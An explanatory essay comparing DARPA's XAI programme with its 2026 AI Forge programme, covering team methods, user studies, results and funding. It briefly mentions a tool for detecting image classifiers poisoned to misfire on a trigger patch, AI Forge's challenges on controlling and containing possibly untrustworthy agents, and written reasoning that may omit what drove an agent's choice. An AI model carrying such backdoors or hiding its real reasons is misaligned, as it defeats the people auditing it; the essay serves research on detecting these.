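- The University of California, Berkeley, led a team that produced the combined text and heatmap explanations by Park and colleagues. The team also planned explanations that would depend on what the user already believed.
- Raytheon BBN, working with MIT and others, matched units in a network to concepts. A system could then explain that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The team also used Grad-CAM.
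- Charles River Analytics systematically included or removed concepts, measured the effect on a network, and built a causal model from the results. It tried this on a network that detected pedestrians.

### How DARPA judged the explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, gave the teams a template for first-phase user studies with four conditions: the explainable system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the explainable system without explanations to the standard one shows whether making a model explainable worsens its performance, as DARPA had assumed it would.

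In the second phase, all teams were supposed to test their systems on common problems, and the 2016 briefing suggested choosing problems that could grow into an international competition. The programme dropped the common problems so that it could cover more kinds of problem. The evaluators instead built a scoring system for user studies, which rated features such as the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. The scores measured how well a study was designed, not whether its explanations had worked. Because the teams reported results for different tasks and users, DARPA had no direct way to rank their methods.

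The psychology team was supposed to build a computational model to predict how good and effective an explanation would be. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. These set out what to measure, such as satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust, and how each might affect the others. An accurate predictive model could have replaced some user studies, but without one, researchers had to test explanations on people.

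The programme's studies had about 12,700 participants. Turek, the programme's second manager, reported in the 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers guided about 1,900 of them through a study in person or by video. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked alone, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowdsourcing is a practical way to recruit large groups, but the results may not apply to intelligence analysts or drone operators.

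### What the managers say they learned

Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, although this preference does not show that people made better decisions with those systems. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

Turek also says that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' results and Xu and colleagues' results for lay people, where explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Turek gives no effect sizes, so his claim is best read as true of some tasks.

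Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested more directly whether people had learned about the model. They used an algorithm to choose example scans for teaching radiologists how a network detected a collapsed lung. The radiologists then predicted the network's answers more accurately than they predicted the condition itself. This suggests they had learned something about the network, although a network that follows simple patterns might be easier to predict than a disease even without the examples.

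The managers also came to doubt the trade-off that DARPA had assumed. They argued that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra supervision, which can help it learn better representations. Turek's example of improved performance is Guided Zoom, a method from the Berkeley team whose developers included Petsiuk and Saenko, two of the creators of RISE. It compares the image evidence behind a prediction with the evidence the network used for that class during training, and can then correct the prediction. These are the accuracies for one network, ResNet-101:

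| Images | Standard network | Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Guided Zoom's gains are useful, but they do not test the argument about extra supervision, because the method uses explanations to check predictions the network has already made. The standard network gets no second check, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation per image.

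Another Berkeley project let people give a self-driving system advice as written rules. Turek says this improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. The safety result matters more, since people can also come to trust an unsafe system.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced one of the more practical results, a tool that helps people who check models find "poisoned" image classifiers. Someone has trained these classifiers to give wrong answers when a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone, but that comparison does not separate the tool's effect from the person's. The programme produced this tool even though Gunning, its first manager, had said in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that he was glad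 the programme had not focused on tools for developers.

Apart from Rudin's criticism, this account of the programme comes from the people who ran it. They were open about the abandoned plans, which makes them more credible, but they chose which successes to present. They concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and that measuring effectiveness needed much more work. They also released a public XAI Toolkit of the teams' code, papers and reports, so other researchers can check at least some of the work.

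### Smaller grants and shared equipment

European funders have also supported research on explanations, sometimes through grants to a single researcher. The European Research Council's Advanced Grants normally provide up to €2.5 million over five years, which is comparable to what DARPA planned to spend on one team in one to three years. One went to the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti for a project, also called XAI, on explaining the decisions of black-box systems. Her group's methods include explaining a decision with a logical rule and listing the input changes that would reverse it.

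In 2024, the US National Science Foundation awarded about $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which funds access to models rather than a particular kind of explanation. The project is led by David Bau of Northeastern University, one of the creators of Network Dissection. It runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. University groups can therefore study models they cannot afford to run, but not commercial models whose developers keep the weights private.

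### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. AI Forge's research agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to NSF, the initial agenda had 15 challenges in three areas (interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness to attack), and the partners planned to revisit them every six months.

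DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that sets out these challenges, calls for "operational interpretability", meaning methods suited to a user's role that help the person understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate failures and make decisions. The report criticises many current methods for giving only "correlational insight", such as showing that a feature mattered. It argues that national security requires testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress.

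The complaint is fair for many heatmaps, but less so for occlusion and activation patching, which are interventions. Charles River Analytics was also building causal explanations with DARPA funding years earlier. The demand to predict behaviour under stress goes further, because an effect found on one prompt may not appear on another.

The agenda had five interpretability challenges, and earlier research suggests an obstacle to each:

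| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability at scale | Reliable tests of which mechanisms cause a decision | Tracing even one prompt can take a lot of human work |
| Failures after many steps | The root cause, found without access to the model's internals | Changing an early step can change everything after it |
| Automated interpretability | Explanations for different users and kinds of data, with continuous checks | Automatic descriptions can be fluent but false |
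| AI agents | A record of how goals, plans, tool use and memory led to an action | Written reasoning can omit what influenced a choice |
| Scientific discovery | Ways to check results that go beyond human expertise | There may be no known answer to compare with |

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of up to one year that cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme website that the company runs, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs. Only US universities and military academies can lead projects, and DARPA wants them to share their results under permissive open-source licences.

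The yearly budget is similar to what DARPA planned for an XAI team, but those teams had four years. One year leaves little time for studies with human participants. Under the XAI programme, a local ethics board and a Defense Department office both had to review each study before it could start.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request and says they confirm an urgent national demand for the programme. The responses do show that universities are interested, but only a few awards are expected each year, so most of the universities that responded will not lead a project soon.

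The programme had no research results to assess by late 2026. In late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first round as closed, and the company's other page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. By late November, GovSignals had posted a revised agenda of nine challenges. Two were on interpretability, one about predicting failures as they emerge and the other about finding their causes. Checking scientific results had moved to a new area called AI assurance. The site did not mention any awards, and it still gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule to appear.

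### What changed between the two programmes

The XAI programme was for analysts and operators deciding whether to rely on a system. AI Forge is also for operators, but it places more emphasis on auditing a system and assigning responsibility after a failure. An operator may have only seconds to consider an explanation, while an investigator may have days but needs a record that other people can check.

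The systems that researchers try to explain have changed too. XAI teams mostly explained classifiers' answers or the decisions of simulated vehicles and game-playing agents. AI Forge also covers agents that set goals, use software tools and update their memory over long tasks. In 2021, the XAI programme's managers wrote that fears of an AI catastrophe had faded into a distant curiosity. Five years later, the AI Forge challenge on containing agents was based on the assumption that an agent may not be trustworthy.

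The largest change is in the standard of evidence. DARPA judged XAI explanations mainly by whether they helped people, whereas AI Forge asks for causal claims that researchers can test and benchmarks relevant to military and intelligence work. This standard is better for assessing faithfulness than a user study is. However, the interpretability challenges do not mention user studies, so a project could identify the true cause of a failure without helping an operator decide when to intervene. The Naval Research Laboratory's comparison of the same system with and without explanations would still be a good way to test whether explanations help with that decision.
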